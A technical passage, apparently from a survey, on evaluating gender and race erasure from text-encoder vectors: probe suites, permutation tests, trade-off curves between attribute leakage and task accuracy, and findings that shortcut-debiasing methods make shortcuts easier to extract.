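In Akbari and colleagues' single-step erasure experiment, described earlier, an SVM reached about 80% while the neural probes stayed at chance. The SVM used γ = 10 and C = 10, the highest values in the suite. The neural probes matched it only after the vectors were reduced to fewer dimensions, with the same reduction that Obliviator applies in every round.

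The reduction can't have added information about gender, because it used only the vectors, and it wasn't designed to help the probes. It keeps only functions of the vector that don't correlate with gender in the training data, so men and women should have about the same average vector afterwards. The networks still succeeded, which makes this a real counterpart to XOR, with equal averages and a strong nonlinear pattern.

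Akbari and colleagues blame the networks' first failure on training difficulty. XOR is a checkerboard with four squares, and a larger board shows how this can happen. With 10,000 squares, women on the black and men on the white, h still determines z exactly, but a network adjusted in small steps from a random start may never find the pattern. An SVM with a large γ only needs training examples in or near most squares to learn the pattern. Its training is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor solution. But with only 1,000 examples for the 10,000 squares, the SVM would mostly fail too.

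An eraser can produce such a board by shuffling men's and women's vectors among each other without making them overlap. Akbari and colleagues point out that someone could still reverse this shuffle, and that true erasure requires the two distributions to match.

Simai and colleagues altered the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to make its text less toxic, then trained new probes to tell which vectors came from toxic prompts. The probes scored 86.8% on the unaltered vectors and 71.3% after MiMiC, a linear map that matches the averages and covariances of the two groups of vectors. The researchers then applied MiMiC's mathematical inverse, which anyone who knows the published map can do, and new probes scored 84.9%. Applying a fixed function to vectors can't create information about toxicity, so the altered vectors still contained it, and the probes trained on them missed at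 least 13.6 percentage points of accuracy.

A deeper network doesn't solve the problem by itself. Akbari and colleagues also tried a network with five hidden layers and random forests, which combine the votes of 100 decision trees. Neither revealed more leakage than the original ten probes. The five-layer network's accuracy on its own training data fell close to chance as Obliviator proceeded. If a flexible probe can't fit its training data, they argue, the two groups probably overlap. They add that the flexibility has to be chosen sensibly, since some classifier can fit almost any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space. They don't mention that a network that is hard to train will have low training accuracy whether or not the groups overlap.

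### Several probe families and a test of dependence

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues tested their own erasure method with a wider range of probes. Their main probe was a network with five hidden layers, the strongest they found in a search. They then probed the erased BERT vectors with a four-layer network, an RBF SVM and a nearest-neighbour probe, which gives each vector the most common label among its nearest training vectors.

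| Probe | Biographies, gender | DIAL mention, race | DIAL sentiment, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| RBF SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Chance | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

The simplest probe detected the most leakage on two of the three tasks. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main results don't depend on the type of probe. That is fair for Biographies and DIAL sentiment, where no probe gets more than about three points above chance, but less convincing for DIAL mention, where the network measured 2.8 points of leakage and nearest neighbours measured 7.2.

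They also tested for dependence without training a classifier, by computing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the vectors and race on held-out tweets. Obliviator uses the same kernel measure. They shuffled the race labels 500 times, recomputed HSIC each time, and rejected independence if the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples of each size.

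| Data | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL mention | Frozen BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL mention | Erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL sentiment | Frozen BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL sentiment | Erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the erased vectors were independent of race, the test would reject about one subsample in 20. Four or more rejections would occur less than 2% of the time, and 10 or 13 would almost never occur. The erased vectors therefore still depend on race, but much less than before erasure. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL mention and 67 on DIAL sentiment. With only 1,000 tweets per subsample, the researchers would not have detected the remaining dependence.

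On DIAL sentiment, the test detected dependence although every probe was within about a point of chance. Accuracy can miss a leak when the classes are unequal, even with a perfect probe, which is another reason to report balanced accuracy. Suppose the probability of Standard American English is 75% given the vectors of half the tweets and 51% given the rest. The most accurate classifier possible always answers "Standard American English" and is right 63% of the time. A probe that gives this answer only for the first half would have a balanced accuracy of about 63%, against 50% for a constant guess.

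The permutation test can detect dependence but doesn't measure how well anyone could predict race. Simai and colleagues trained their eraser to minimise an approximation of HSIC, so a test based on a different measure might reject more often.

### Whether a probe can be too flexible

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the opposite concern, that a very flexible probe may learn the task itself. This concern is reasonable when researchers want to know whether an encoder represents grammar, because with enough training data, a large probe might work out parts of speech from vectors that only identify the words.

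It has less force when the question is whether an attribute has been removed. A probe's only input is h, and for any function f,

$$I(f(h); z) \le I(h; z)$$

so its predictions can't contain more information about z than the vectors do, however flexible the probe is.

Flexible probes still raise some concerns. They benefit most from duplicate texts, since a nearest-neighbour probe can copy the label of the duplicate in its training data. They also overfit, so a larger probe can score lower than a smaller one. A suite of probes should therefore include simple ones.

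How strong the probe must be also depends on who might extract the attribute. A leak that takes 100,000 labelled examples to exploit may not matter to someone who only wants to keep a particular linear classifier from using gender. *LEACE* makes the related point that protection against a family of classifiers is enough if the family is expressive relative to the model that will use the vectors. But people who publish vectors usually can't control which models others train on them.

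For the target task y, the right probe is the classifier the user intends to train. A stronger probe could recover information about professions that this classifier would miss, and so hide damage from the debiasing.

### A suite for all three encoders

A defensible suite for z combines probes that fail in different ways. The settings below are a reasonable starting point.

| Probe | Settings | Reason to include it |
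|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Five penalties | Measures linear leakage on new texts |
| Scikit-learn's default network | Three seeds | Allows comparison with older papers |
| Networks with two and five hidden layers of 128 units | Three seeds, three learning rates | Can learn more complex patterns |
| RBF SVM | Three values of γ, two of C | Can follow fine patterns and doesn't depend on a random start |
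| Nearest neighbours | 5 and 50 neighbours | Needs no training |

The values of γ have to match the scale of the vectors. Akbari and colleagues' values suit vectors of about length one, whose squared distances are at most 4. Standardised BERT vectors have an average squared distance of 2 × 768 = 1,536, so with γ = 0.5 the similarity of a typical pair is e⁻⁷⁶⁸, or practically zero. The SVM would treat almost all texts as unrelated and fail for that reason alone. It is safer to set γ to 0.1, 1 and 10 divided by the median squared distance, computed separately for each encoder.

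Given what happened to Akbari and colleagues' networks, the evaluator should run every probe on both the full vectors and reduced-dimension versions of them. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, is the easiest way to reduce them. It can discard a low-variance direction that contains z, so the reduced vectors should supplement the full ones, not replace them. If SVMs are too slow on the whole probe set, a random sample of 20,000 texts is enough, as long as every encoder is probed on the same sample.

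An evaluation should run the whole suite of probes on the pre-trained, fine-tuned and debiased encoders and any matched control, and choose the best probe for each encoder on held-out data. Publishing the other probes' scores also helps, because a large gap between probe families, as on DIAL mention, suggests that another type of probe might find still more. A permutation test at several sample sizes can then show whether the probes missed any dependence.

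If every probe scores at chance on the debiased vectors, a planted signal can show how large a leak the suite can detect. The evaluator picks two coordinates whose product is independent of z and sets their signs in a random 20% of texts so that the product is positive for women and negative for men. With balanced classes, the best possible probe would then score about 60%. If the suite still scores 50%, its result on the original vectors can't rule out a leak of ten percentage points.

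## Weighing attribute removal against target-task loss

Replacing every vector with zeros would remove all gender information, but it would also make the vectors useless. An evaluation therefore needs both a leakage score and a score for how well the same vectors still predict the target task.

### Where to measure the loss from

Target-task loss and the drop in attribute accuracy are measured against the same baseline. This is the fine-tuned encoder if debiasing happens during task training, or the same vectors before erasure if debiasing is post hoc. Remaining leakage is how far attribute accuracy after debiasing is from chance.

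The target task also has a chance level, since always answering "professor" gets about 29% of the biographies right. A method that lowers profession accuracy from 80.9% to 55.8% therefore keeps only about half of what the vectors added above that baseline, 26.8 of 51.9 points.

The random-erasure control in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* also helps interpret task loss. The task is to predict whether a forum answer was helpful. On the forum about English, averaged over three encoders, removing 50 directions associated with the users' self-descriptions lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 61.5%. Removing 50 random directions lowered it to 62.5%, so about half the loss would have come from removing any 50 directions.

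### FaRM and INLP on Biographies

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi erased gender from frozen biography vectors without using the profession labels. Their leakage results appeared earlier, but the profession scores change the assessment of the method.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, before erasure | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| BERT, INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| BERT, FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% |
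| FastText, before erasure | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| FastText, INLP | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| FastText, FaRM | 57.6% | 54.8% |

One method dominates another, and is the easy choice, if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, with the same original vectors and probes. Neither FaRM nor INLP dominates the other here, because FaRM hides gender far better while INLP keeps far more information about profession.

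Dividing the points of gender accuracy removed by the points of profession accuracy lost is not enough to choose between methods. On BERT, this ratio is 4.7/3.1 = 1.5 for INLP and 44.0/25.1 = 1.8 for FaRM, so the two look similar. But INLP's vectors still reveal the gender of 19 people in 20, so they are no use to someone who needs to hide gender from a nonlinear classifier. On FastText, the ratio is 8.8 for INLP and 1.6 for FaRM. A method can also score high while removing very little, since removing one point of gender accuracy and losing 0.01 points of profession accuracy gives a ratio of 100. The ratio is undefined when the task loss is zero, as it is for AdS on PAN16 with gender.

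A more useful yardstick is a deliberately stupid eraser that replaces a random share of the vectors with zeros and leaves the others alone. On the zeroed vectors, the best a probe can do is guess the largest class. If a share r of the BERT vectors survives, the two accuracies are

$$\text{gender} = 53.9 + 45.7\,r \qquad \text{profession} = 29 + 51.9\,r$$

Randomly zeroing about 10% of the vectors lowers gender accuracy to INLP's 94.9% and leaves profession accuracy at 75.6%, only 2.2 points below INLP's 77.8%. Matching FaRM's gender accuracy of 55.6% requires zeroing 96% of the vectors, which leaves profession accuracy at about 31%, far below FaRM's 55.8%. So FaRM does much better than random deletion, even though it loses a lot of profession accuracy, while INLP on BERT does only slightly better.

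### The same method with target labels

FaRM loses much less target-task performance when it can use the target labels. This version changes BERT's weights during task training, so the comparison is with fine-tuned BERT. The last two columns show how far the attribute probe's F1 is from the majority baseline.

| Task, z | Task F1, fine-tuned | Task F1, FaRM | Distance for z, fine-tuned | Distance for z, FaRM |
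|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL sentiment, race | 76.9 | 73.2 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| DIAL mention, race | 81.7 | 78.8 | 28.7 | 0.3 |
| PAN16 mention, gender | 89.7 | 88.7 | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| PAN16 mention, age | 89.3 | 88.6 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Biographies, gender | 99.9 | 99.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |

On the tweets, FaRM lowers task F1 by 0.7 to 3.7 points and appears to remove the attribute completely. But Akbari and colleagues, using ten probes, still found race on DIAL after FaRM, so the losses of 3.7 and 2.9 points there came with only partial removal.

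Removing two attributes lowers the target-task score a little more than removing one. On the part of PAN16 with labels for both age and gender, fine-tuned BERT scores 88.6 on the mention task, and the two versions of FaRM that remove both attributes score 87.0 and 86.4.

On Biographies, FaRM leaves profession F1 unchanged, but it lowers the gender probe's score by only 0.9 points. The unchanged F1 is therefore weak evidence that the labels prevent task loss, because removing so little gender information would be unlikely to hurt profession prediction anyway.

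### The limit that correlated labels set

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that FaRM without labels loses so much profession accuracy because gender and profession are highly correlated in the biographies. They cite Zhao and Gordon, who showed in 2019 that representations trade usefulness for fairness when the two labels are correlated. The limit on this trade-off is easy to derive, and it requires a much smaller loss of accuracy than FaRM's.

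Take two groups, a and b, and a target label y that is 0 or 1. The base rates p_a and p_b are the shares of each group with y = 1. Suppose the predictions are independent of the group, so the classifier predicts 1 for the same share q of both. If a share q of group a gets the prediction 1 but a share p_a really belongs to class 1, at least |q − p_a| of the predictions in that group must be wrong. The same holds for group b, so

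$$\text{err}_a + \text{err}_b \;\ge\; |q - p_a| + |q - p_b| \;\ge\; |p_a - p_b|$$

If the vectors are independent of z, every classifier that uses only those vectors makes predictions independent of z, so the limit applies to all of them.

Suppose 80% of the happy tweets are in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English, with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. Then 80% of the African-American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English ones. The error rates on the two dialects sum to at least 60%, so their mean is at least 30% and accuracy can't exceed 70%. The cap rises to 80% with a 70/30 split and 90% with a 60/40 split, and there is no cap if dialect and sentiment are uncorrelated.

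With 28 professions, the difference in base rates becomes half the sum of the differences over all the classes:

$$\text{err}_a + \text{err}_b \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \big|P(y=k \mid a) - P(y=k \mid b)\big|$$

The FaRM study reports enough to estimate the highest accuracy possible on Biographies once gender information is fully removed. The differences between how often fine-tuned BERT predicts each profession for men and for women sum to 0.46. Since those predictions are 99.9% correct, the sum for the true professions must also be very close to 0.46. (For frozen BERT, whose predictions are less accurate, Akbari and colleagues report an average difference of 0.0204 per profession, or 0.57 over all 28.) After removal, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 0.23, and with the dataset's shares of men and women, accuracy can't exceed about 89%.

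FaRM's 55.8% is 33 points below that cap, and even the unerased vectors reach only 80.9%. The correlation between the labels doesn't by itself force FaRM's 25-point loss relative to the unerased vectors. It may contribute, because an encoder that recognises nurses partly by gender cues will do so less well without them. The size of this effect depends on how much the encoder relies on those cues.

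An encoder that predicts 99.9% of professions correctly exceeds the 89% cap, so its vectors can't be independent of gender. If there were equal numbers of men and women, someone who knew only each person's profession could guess gender with an accuracy of (1 + 0.23)/2, or about 61.5%. The gender probe scores 62.3 on fine-tuned BERT and 61.4 on FaRM, so profession alone may explain nearly all the leakage in both. The probe scores 57.1 on AdS, which has the same profession F1, so it probably underestimates how much its vectors reveal about gender.

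### Skewed tweets

With DIAL, researchers can test the effect of correlation directly by choosing tweets that make race and sentiment as correlated as they like. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi did this with DeepMoji vectors, as did Akbari and colleagues, and both groups erased race without using the sentiment labels. The column headings give the share of happy tweets that are in African-American English, which is also the share of sad tweets that are in Standard American English. Each cell gives sentiment accuracy, with race accuracy in brackets.

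| Vectors | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure (FaRM study) | 75.5 (87.7) | 75.5 (87.8) | 74.4 (87.3) | 71.9 (87.4) |
| INLP | 75.1 (69.5) | 73.1 (82.2) | 69.2 (80.3) | 64.5 (69.9) |
| FaRM | 74.8 (54.2) | 73.2 (69.9) | 67.3 (69.0) | 63.5 (52.1) |
| Obliviator, early | 75.3 (75) | 74.7 (75) | 73.9 (75) | 70.4 (75) |
| Obliviator, later | 74.8 (65) | 72.9 (65) | 68.8 (65) | 64.1 (65) |
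| Obliviator, near the end | 74.5 (55) | 69.6 (55) | 62.8 (55) | 57.8 (55) |

The 70% cap applies to the last column only if the test tweets are as skewed as the training tweets, and they almost certainly aren't. If they were, a classifier could use race to guess sentiment, so accuracy before erasure should rise with the skew. Instead, it falls from 75.5% to 71.9%.

The fairness scores also suggest that the test data were balanced. In a balanced test set, the difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts "happy" equals the average of the differences among truly happy and truly sad tweets. In the 80% column, before erasure, both numbers are 0.38 in Akbari and colleagues' results and 0.41 in the FaRM study. In a test set with the same 80/20 skew, the overall difference would have been above 0.5, because more of the tweets in African-American English would have been truly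 happy.

On balanced test tweets, perfect accuracy and complete independence from race are compatible. Obliviator nevertheless loses 14.6 points in the last column, against 0.9 in the first (Akbari and colleagues' own starting accuracies are 72.4% and 75.4%). The loss comes from the tweets it learned from. Suppose a classifier predicts "happy" for a share t of the happy tweets and a share f of the sad ones, and treats both groups alike. Its predictions are independent of race in the skewed training tweets only if

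$$0.8\,t + 0.2\,f = 0.2\,t + 0.8\,f$$

which means t = f, so that the classifier ignores sentiment altogether and scores 50% on the balanced test. Obliviator's 57.8% is most of the way there. Akbari and colleagues make the practical point that an eraser trained on unrepresentative data will remove a correlation that doesn't exist where people use the vectors. Someone who can rebalance the erasure data should do so before trying a more sophisticated method.

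Comparing the methods with each other is harder. In the 70% column, the early Obliviator vectors are better than INLP's on both scores, and the later ones are better than FaRM's on both. Obliviator's race accuracies are the highest of ten probes, while the other methods' come from a single network, so its advantage in this column is, if anything, understated. In the 80% column, FaRM's 63.5% sentiment accuracy and 52.1% race accuracy look much better than Obliviator's 57.8% and 55%, but it is unknown whether they would still look better under ten probes.

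### Trade-off curves

In FaRM's row of that table, race accuracy rises from 54.2% to 69.9% and then falls to 52.1%, so FaRM erased much more race information in some columns than in others. Its sentiment loss is 7.1 points in the 70% column and 8.4 in the 80% column, but these numbers don't show the effect of the skew, because the amount of erasure also changed. This problem arises because each cell reports only the single point at which training happened to stop.

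A trade-off curve avoids this by plotting target-task accuracy against attribute accuracy as debiasing gets stronger. Almost every method has a setting that produces the points:

| Method | What to vary |
|---|---|
| INLP | Number of rounds |
| SAL | Number of directions removed |
| Obliviator | Number of rounds |
| AdS, FaRM with target labels | Weight on removal |
| Simai and colleagues' method | Weight on independence, with a new model for each value |

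The 70% column for Obliviator gives a rough curve of sentiment accuracy against race accuracy. Lowering race accuracy to 75% reduces sentiment accuracy by 0.3 points. The next ten points of race accuracy reduce it by another 5.1, and the ten after that by 5.9. A study that reported only the end point would show a loss of 11.3 points, although a user who could accept 75% race accuracy would lose only 0.3. Erasure also slows toward the end. On biographies encoded with frozen BERT, Akbari and colleagues needed 22 seconds to bring gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to get from 60% to chance.

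FaRM has such a curve too, though the published comparison with INLP shows only one end of it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi mention in a footnote that using a shallower network or stopping training earlier kept profession accuracy high but left significant gender leakage. Those intermediate points are the ones to compare with INLP's 94.9%. When FaRM is trained with target labels, adjusting the weight on its debiasing term is a poor way to get them, because the results barely change between 0.0001 and 1, and at 10 the model fails to learn the target task.

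We can compare two curves by their task accuracy at the same level of leakage. If one curve is higher at every level, its method is better. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much leakage the user can accept, and averaging over each curve hides that dependence, as the ratio did.

### Obliviator in four settings

Each round of Obliviator gives a point on a curve, so Akbari and colleagues could examine separately how much fine-tuning and target labels contribute to preserving target-task performance on BERT vectors.

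| | Without target labels | With target labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen BERT** | Clear losses | Very little loss on DIAL mention; a smaller benefit on Biographies |
| **Fine-tuned BERT** | Little loss on DIAL mention; Biographies hold up until late in the erasure | Very little loss on either DIAL task; much better than without labels on Biographies |

On DIAL mention, either target-task labels or fine-tuning is enough to preserve the target information. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to how Obliviator preserves information. Its kernel measure is a single sum, so optimisation loses weak patterns of dependence first. Whether a tweet addresses another user is a yes-or-no distinction, which is a weak pattern among everything that frozen BERT encodes. Using the labels protects this distinction explicitly, while fine-tuning makes it so prominent that preserving the vector as a whole preserves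 it too.

On Biographies, the 28 professions already account for much of what the frozen vectors contain, so labels add less at first. The labels matter more towards the end, when the remaining gender information is harder to separate from the professions. This explanation fits the curves, though Akbari and colleagues didn't measure the strength of these patterns directly.

On frozen DeepSeek vectors, erasure with target labels reduced gender prediction to chance with only a mild drop in profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reveals what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". This contradicts the usual reading of FaRM's loss, because a better encoder wouldn't help if gender and profession were inseparable in the biographies themselves.

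### How much of the loss came from the method

A result from October 2026 suggests that the encoder was often not the cause either. Simai and colleagues erase gender with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The first compresses h into an erased vector v, and the second tries to reconstruct h from v and the person's gender. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between v and gender. Because the second network already receives gender, v does not need to encode it.

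The reason for using reconstruction is a short piece of information theory. Write H for entropy and I for mutual information. If v is a function of h and independent of z, then

$$I(h; v) = H(h \mid z) - H(h \mid v, z)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about h that remains once v and z are known, and it is zero when the second network can reconstruct h perfectly. So among all vectors independent of gender, those that allow the best reconstruction keep the most information. Obliviator's kernel measure lacks this property because its maximum depends on the choice of kernel, so maximising it can select vectors that suit the kernel over vectors that contain more information.

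Simai and colleagues used no profession labels for erasure and compared profession accuracy at similar gender accuracies.

| Frozen encoder | Gender accuracy | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% without labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

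On DIAL mention, the new method matches Obliviator with target labels, and on DIAL sentiment it does better when leakage is low. The Llama result is taken at a higher gender accuracy than the others, so its 81% doesn't show that Llama separates gender from profession better than DeepSeek.

The BERT row is the most informative because three methods started from the same kind of frozen vectors and ended near the same gender accuracy. Profession accuracy starts at about 81%. FaRM and Obliviator without labels both lose about 25 points, Obliviator with labels loses 20, and the method of Simai and colleagues loses about 7. Since the biographies and the encoder are the same, at least 18 of FaRM's 25 points came from the method, and the correlated labels and BERT itself can together account for at most 7. The numbers are slightly imprecise because the studies used different probes and Simai and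 colleagues report each method's best seed, but neither difference is likely to produce an 18-point gap. FaRM's 55.6% also comes from a weaker probe, and a stronger one could only make FaRM look worse.

Akbari and colleagues also report that FaRM's profession accuracy falls nearly to chance on GPT-2 vectors, while Obliviator's curve is about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT. If GPT-2 had tied professions more tightly to gender, both methods should have lost accuracy.

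Akbari and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's advantage over BERT to a cleaner separation of the two attributes, but this explanation needs the same correction. The new method scores about 74% on BERT and 76% on DeepSeek at almost the same gender accuracy. Most of the difference between the two models under Obliviator may have been due to Obliviator performing poorly on BERT.

It is less clear whether reconstruction made the difference, because the two methods also differ in their networks and training procedure. The loss cannot be expected to reach zero either. Simai and colleagues prove their guarantees for the case where everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, and they state that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are otherwise incompatible. The biographies violate this assumption, but when Simai and colleagues gradually increased the dependence in a simulation, a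 small violation did only a little harm.

### Usefulness for other tasks

Profession accuracy measures performance on only one task, and people who publish vectors without knowing how others will use them need to preserve the rest of the information too. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, tested erasure on GLUE, a standard set of nine language-understanding tasks such as detecting paraphrases. They compared INLP with SAL, which removes the few directions that covary most with the attribute. The BERT figures below are for erasure with known gender labels.

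| Vectors | GLUE average | Profession accuracy, Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.92 | 79% |
| BERT, INLP | 78.22 | 68% |
| BERT, SAL | 77.72 | 79% |

INLP lowers the score on Biographies by 11 points but does not lower it on GLUE, so a reader who saw only the GLUE results would conclude that it is harmless. Across BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, no GLUE average fell by more than 0.2 points after either kind of erasure.

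Much of the change in these averages is noise. WNLI, one of the nine tasks, has only 71 development examples, so a single answer changes its score by 1.4 points. WNLI accounts for two thirds of INLP's apparent gain, and without it SAL's small loss would be a small gain.

The GLUE result is also weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. Few GLUE tasks have much to do with gender, so a good eraser should have little effect on them. The scores are also as high as BERT's when all its weights are fine-tuned for each task, for example 84.7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. If Shao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT this way, the encoder could learn to compensate for a projection on its output, which isn't possible when the vectors are frozen.

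The loss from INLP on Biographies also varies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi lost only 3.1 points with the same encoder, compared with 11 for Shao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues learned their projection from 30,000 biographies, a small part of the data, which may explain some of the difference.

They report another general test, which checks whether a language model still ranks a meaningful word above an unrelated one when filling a gap in a sentence. Even between two simple linear methods, which one scores higher depends on the model. When gender is erased, BERT goes from 84.2% to 83.1% with INLP and to 84.7% with SAL. For GPT-2, INLP leaves the score at 91.0%, while SAL lowers it to 89.3%.

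Some studies measure retained information without using a task. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that FaRM's word vectors have a rank of 247, against 210 for INLP's, and take this to suggest that FaRM retains more information. Rank is a crude guide to retained information because it counts a direction fully even if the vectors vary little along it. On the biographies, profession accuracy was 22 points lower with FaRM than with INLP.

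Reconstruction error is more promising. Let u stand for everything in h apart from the attribute, and suppose that, for a known z, any small change in h corresponds to a change in u at most L times as large. Simai and colleagues show that if the average squared error in rebuilding h from v and z is ε, someone with v and z can recover u with an average squared error of at most L²ε. This covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. But nobody knows L for a real encoder, so an evaluator still has to probe the frozen erased vectors on several tasks, including at least one that correlates with the attribute.

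## Debiased encoders that still hold the attribute, or hold more of it

AdS, FaRM and the post-hoc methods are all designed to change the vector. Another large family of debiasing methods corrects the training data or the model's predictions, and has no term in its loss for what a probe could recover from h. These methods still change the encoder, because it trains on different examples or with different weights, but they don't control whether leakage rises or falls. Determining which happened requires a comparison with the fine-tuned encoder.

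### Shortcuts in language-understanding datasets

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, made this comparison for shortcuts, which are surface features of a text that happen to predict the label in one dataset. Unlike with gender or race, debiasing here aims to make the model answer correctly even when the shortcut predicts the wrong label, not to protect anyone from a probe that detects it.

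They used three English datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, the model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it classifies whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. Hypotheses with a word like "not" or "nobody" often contradict the premise. Hypotheses whose words all occur in the premise (overlap), or that repeat a stretch of it word for word (subsequence), are often entailed. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on overlap will predict that it does.

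The debiasing methods all begin with a weak model that learns the shortcut and little else, because it is very small, has seen few examples or receives only the shortcut features. Debiased focal loss (DFL) then uses the probability p_b that this weak model gives the correct label, and multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

$$(1 - p_b)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 0.64 if that probability is only 20%. Training therefore concentrates on the examples where the shortcut fails. Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and uses the main model alone afterwards. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match a teacher model whose confidence is scaled down on examples where the weak model gives the correct label a high probability.

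Mendelson and Belinkov trained every model with five seeds. They then used a linear probe to detect the shortcut in BERT's pooled CLS vector, on data where half the texts had the shortcut. Their main score is compression, which is higher when the shortcut is easier to extract. The last column gives the range over six to eight debiased models.

| Dataset, shortcut | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Debiased |
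|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, overlap | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| MNLI, subsequence | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 |
| MNLI, negation | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 |
| SNLI, overlap | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 |
| SNLI, subsequence | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 |
| SNLI, negation | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 |
| FEVER, negation | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 |

Of the 50 debiased results, 46 are above the fine-tuned baseline. The four exceptions are two models on SNLI, each probed for overlap and for subsequences. On FEVER, most of the increases are within about one standard deviation of the baseline. On MNLI, fine-tuning raises compression for overlap by 1.3 and debiasing raises it by a further 0.4 to 1.7, so a researcher who compared the debiased encoders only with the pre-trained one would attribute an increase of up to 3.0 to debiasing.

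The debiased models did become more robust. HANS is a test set in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. On the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, the fine-tuned model was right 38.9% of the time and the debiased models between 53.2% and 75.3%. Two versions of DFL with a very small weak model scored highest on HANS, and overlap was also easiest to extract from their vectors.

The values themselves may be too high. A BERT with random weights scores about 1.4 on every shortcut, and pre-trained BERT scores 1.57 for negation on MNLI although the probe's accuracy there is 52.8%, hardly above chance. This could happen if the program measured the online code with natural logarithms and the uniform code with base 2, because vectors without any information would then score 1/ln 2 = 1.44 instead of 1. This is a guess from the published numbers, but such a mismatch would scale every row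 by the same factor and leave the order of the encoders unchanged.

The evidence that debiasing makes the shortcut easier to extract is better than the evidence that *stronger* debiasing makes it easier still. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated each debiased model's gain in robustness with its gain in compression. Six of the seven correlations are positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation on MNLI is −0.26. But each correlation uses only six to eight models, too few for any to reach significance at the 5% level. Better evidence comes from varying the debiasing strength γ within a single method. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4 on MNLI, compression rose for both overlap and subsequences.

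### Why debiasing made the shortcut easier to extract

One possible explanation is that debiased encoders hold more linguistic information of every kind. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this with nine standard probing tasks, such as the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject. The debiased models' average is slightly higher than the fine-tuned baseline on all nine, but the increase is only 6% or 7% for tense and subject number, compared with about a third for overlap. A general improvement might account for a small part of the effect.

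Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose a better explanation, which depends on whether the task needs the feature. Changing the director's name in a film review doesn't affect whether the review is positive. A negation word such as "not" can't determine by itself whether two sentences contradict each other, but a reader has to know whether it is there to decide. A model that handles such a feature properly has to represent both the feature and the words it combines with.

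The arithmetic of PoE leads to the same distinction. Write s for the shortcut and t for the rest of the text. Training is at its optimum when the product of the two models matches the true probabilities, so the main model's output p_m must satisfy

$$p_m(y \mid s, t) \propto \frac{P(y \mid s, t)}{p_b(y \mid s)}$$

If s and t are independent given the label, and the weak model has learned P(y | s) exactly, the right-hand side reduces to P(t | y) and the main model does not need s. If s and t interact, as word overlap and word order do, s generally stays in the formula, and the main model needs it to determine when to correct for the shortcut.

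Joshi and colleagues first tested their explanation on artificial sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, but it correlated with the presence of the symbol "2". In the other, the presence of "2" reversed the label. They trained a small LSTM at different strengths of correlation. As the correlation weakened, the presence of "2" became harder to extract in the first task, but in the second, where the label depended on it, it stayed easy to extract even with no correlation.

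They then used MNLI and RoBERTa-large. They added "!!" to a quarter of the hypotheses as an irrelevant feature, and 90% of those hypotheses were in neutral pairs. In the table, "subsampling" means dropping examples until the feature no longer predicts the label.

| Training | Compression, overlap | Compression, "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
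| PoE | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| DFL | 3.9 | 48.5 |

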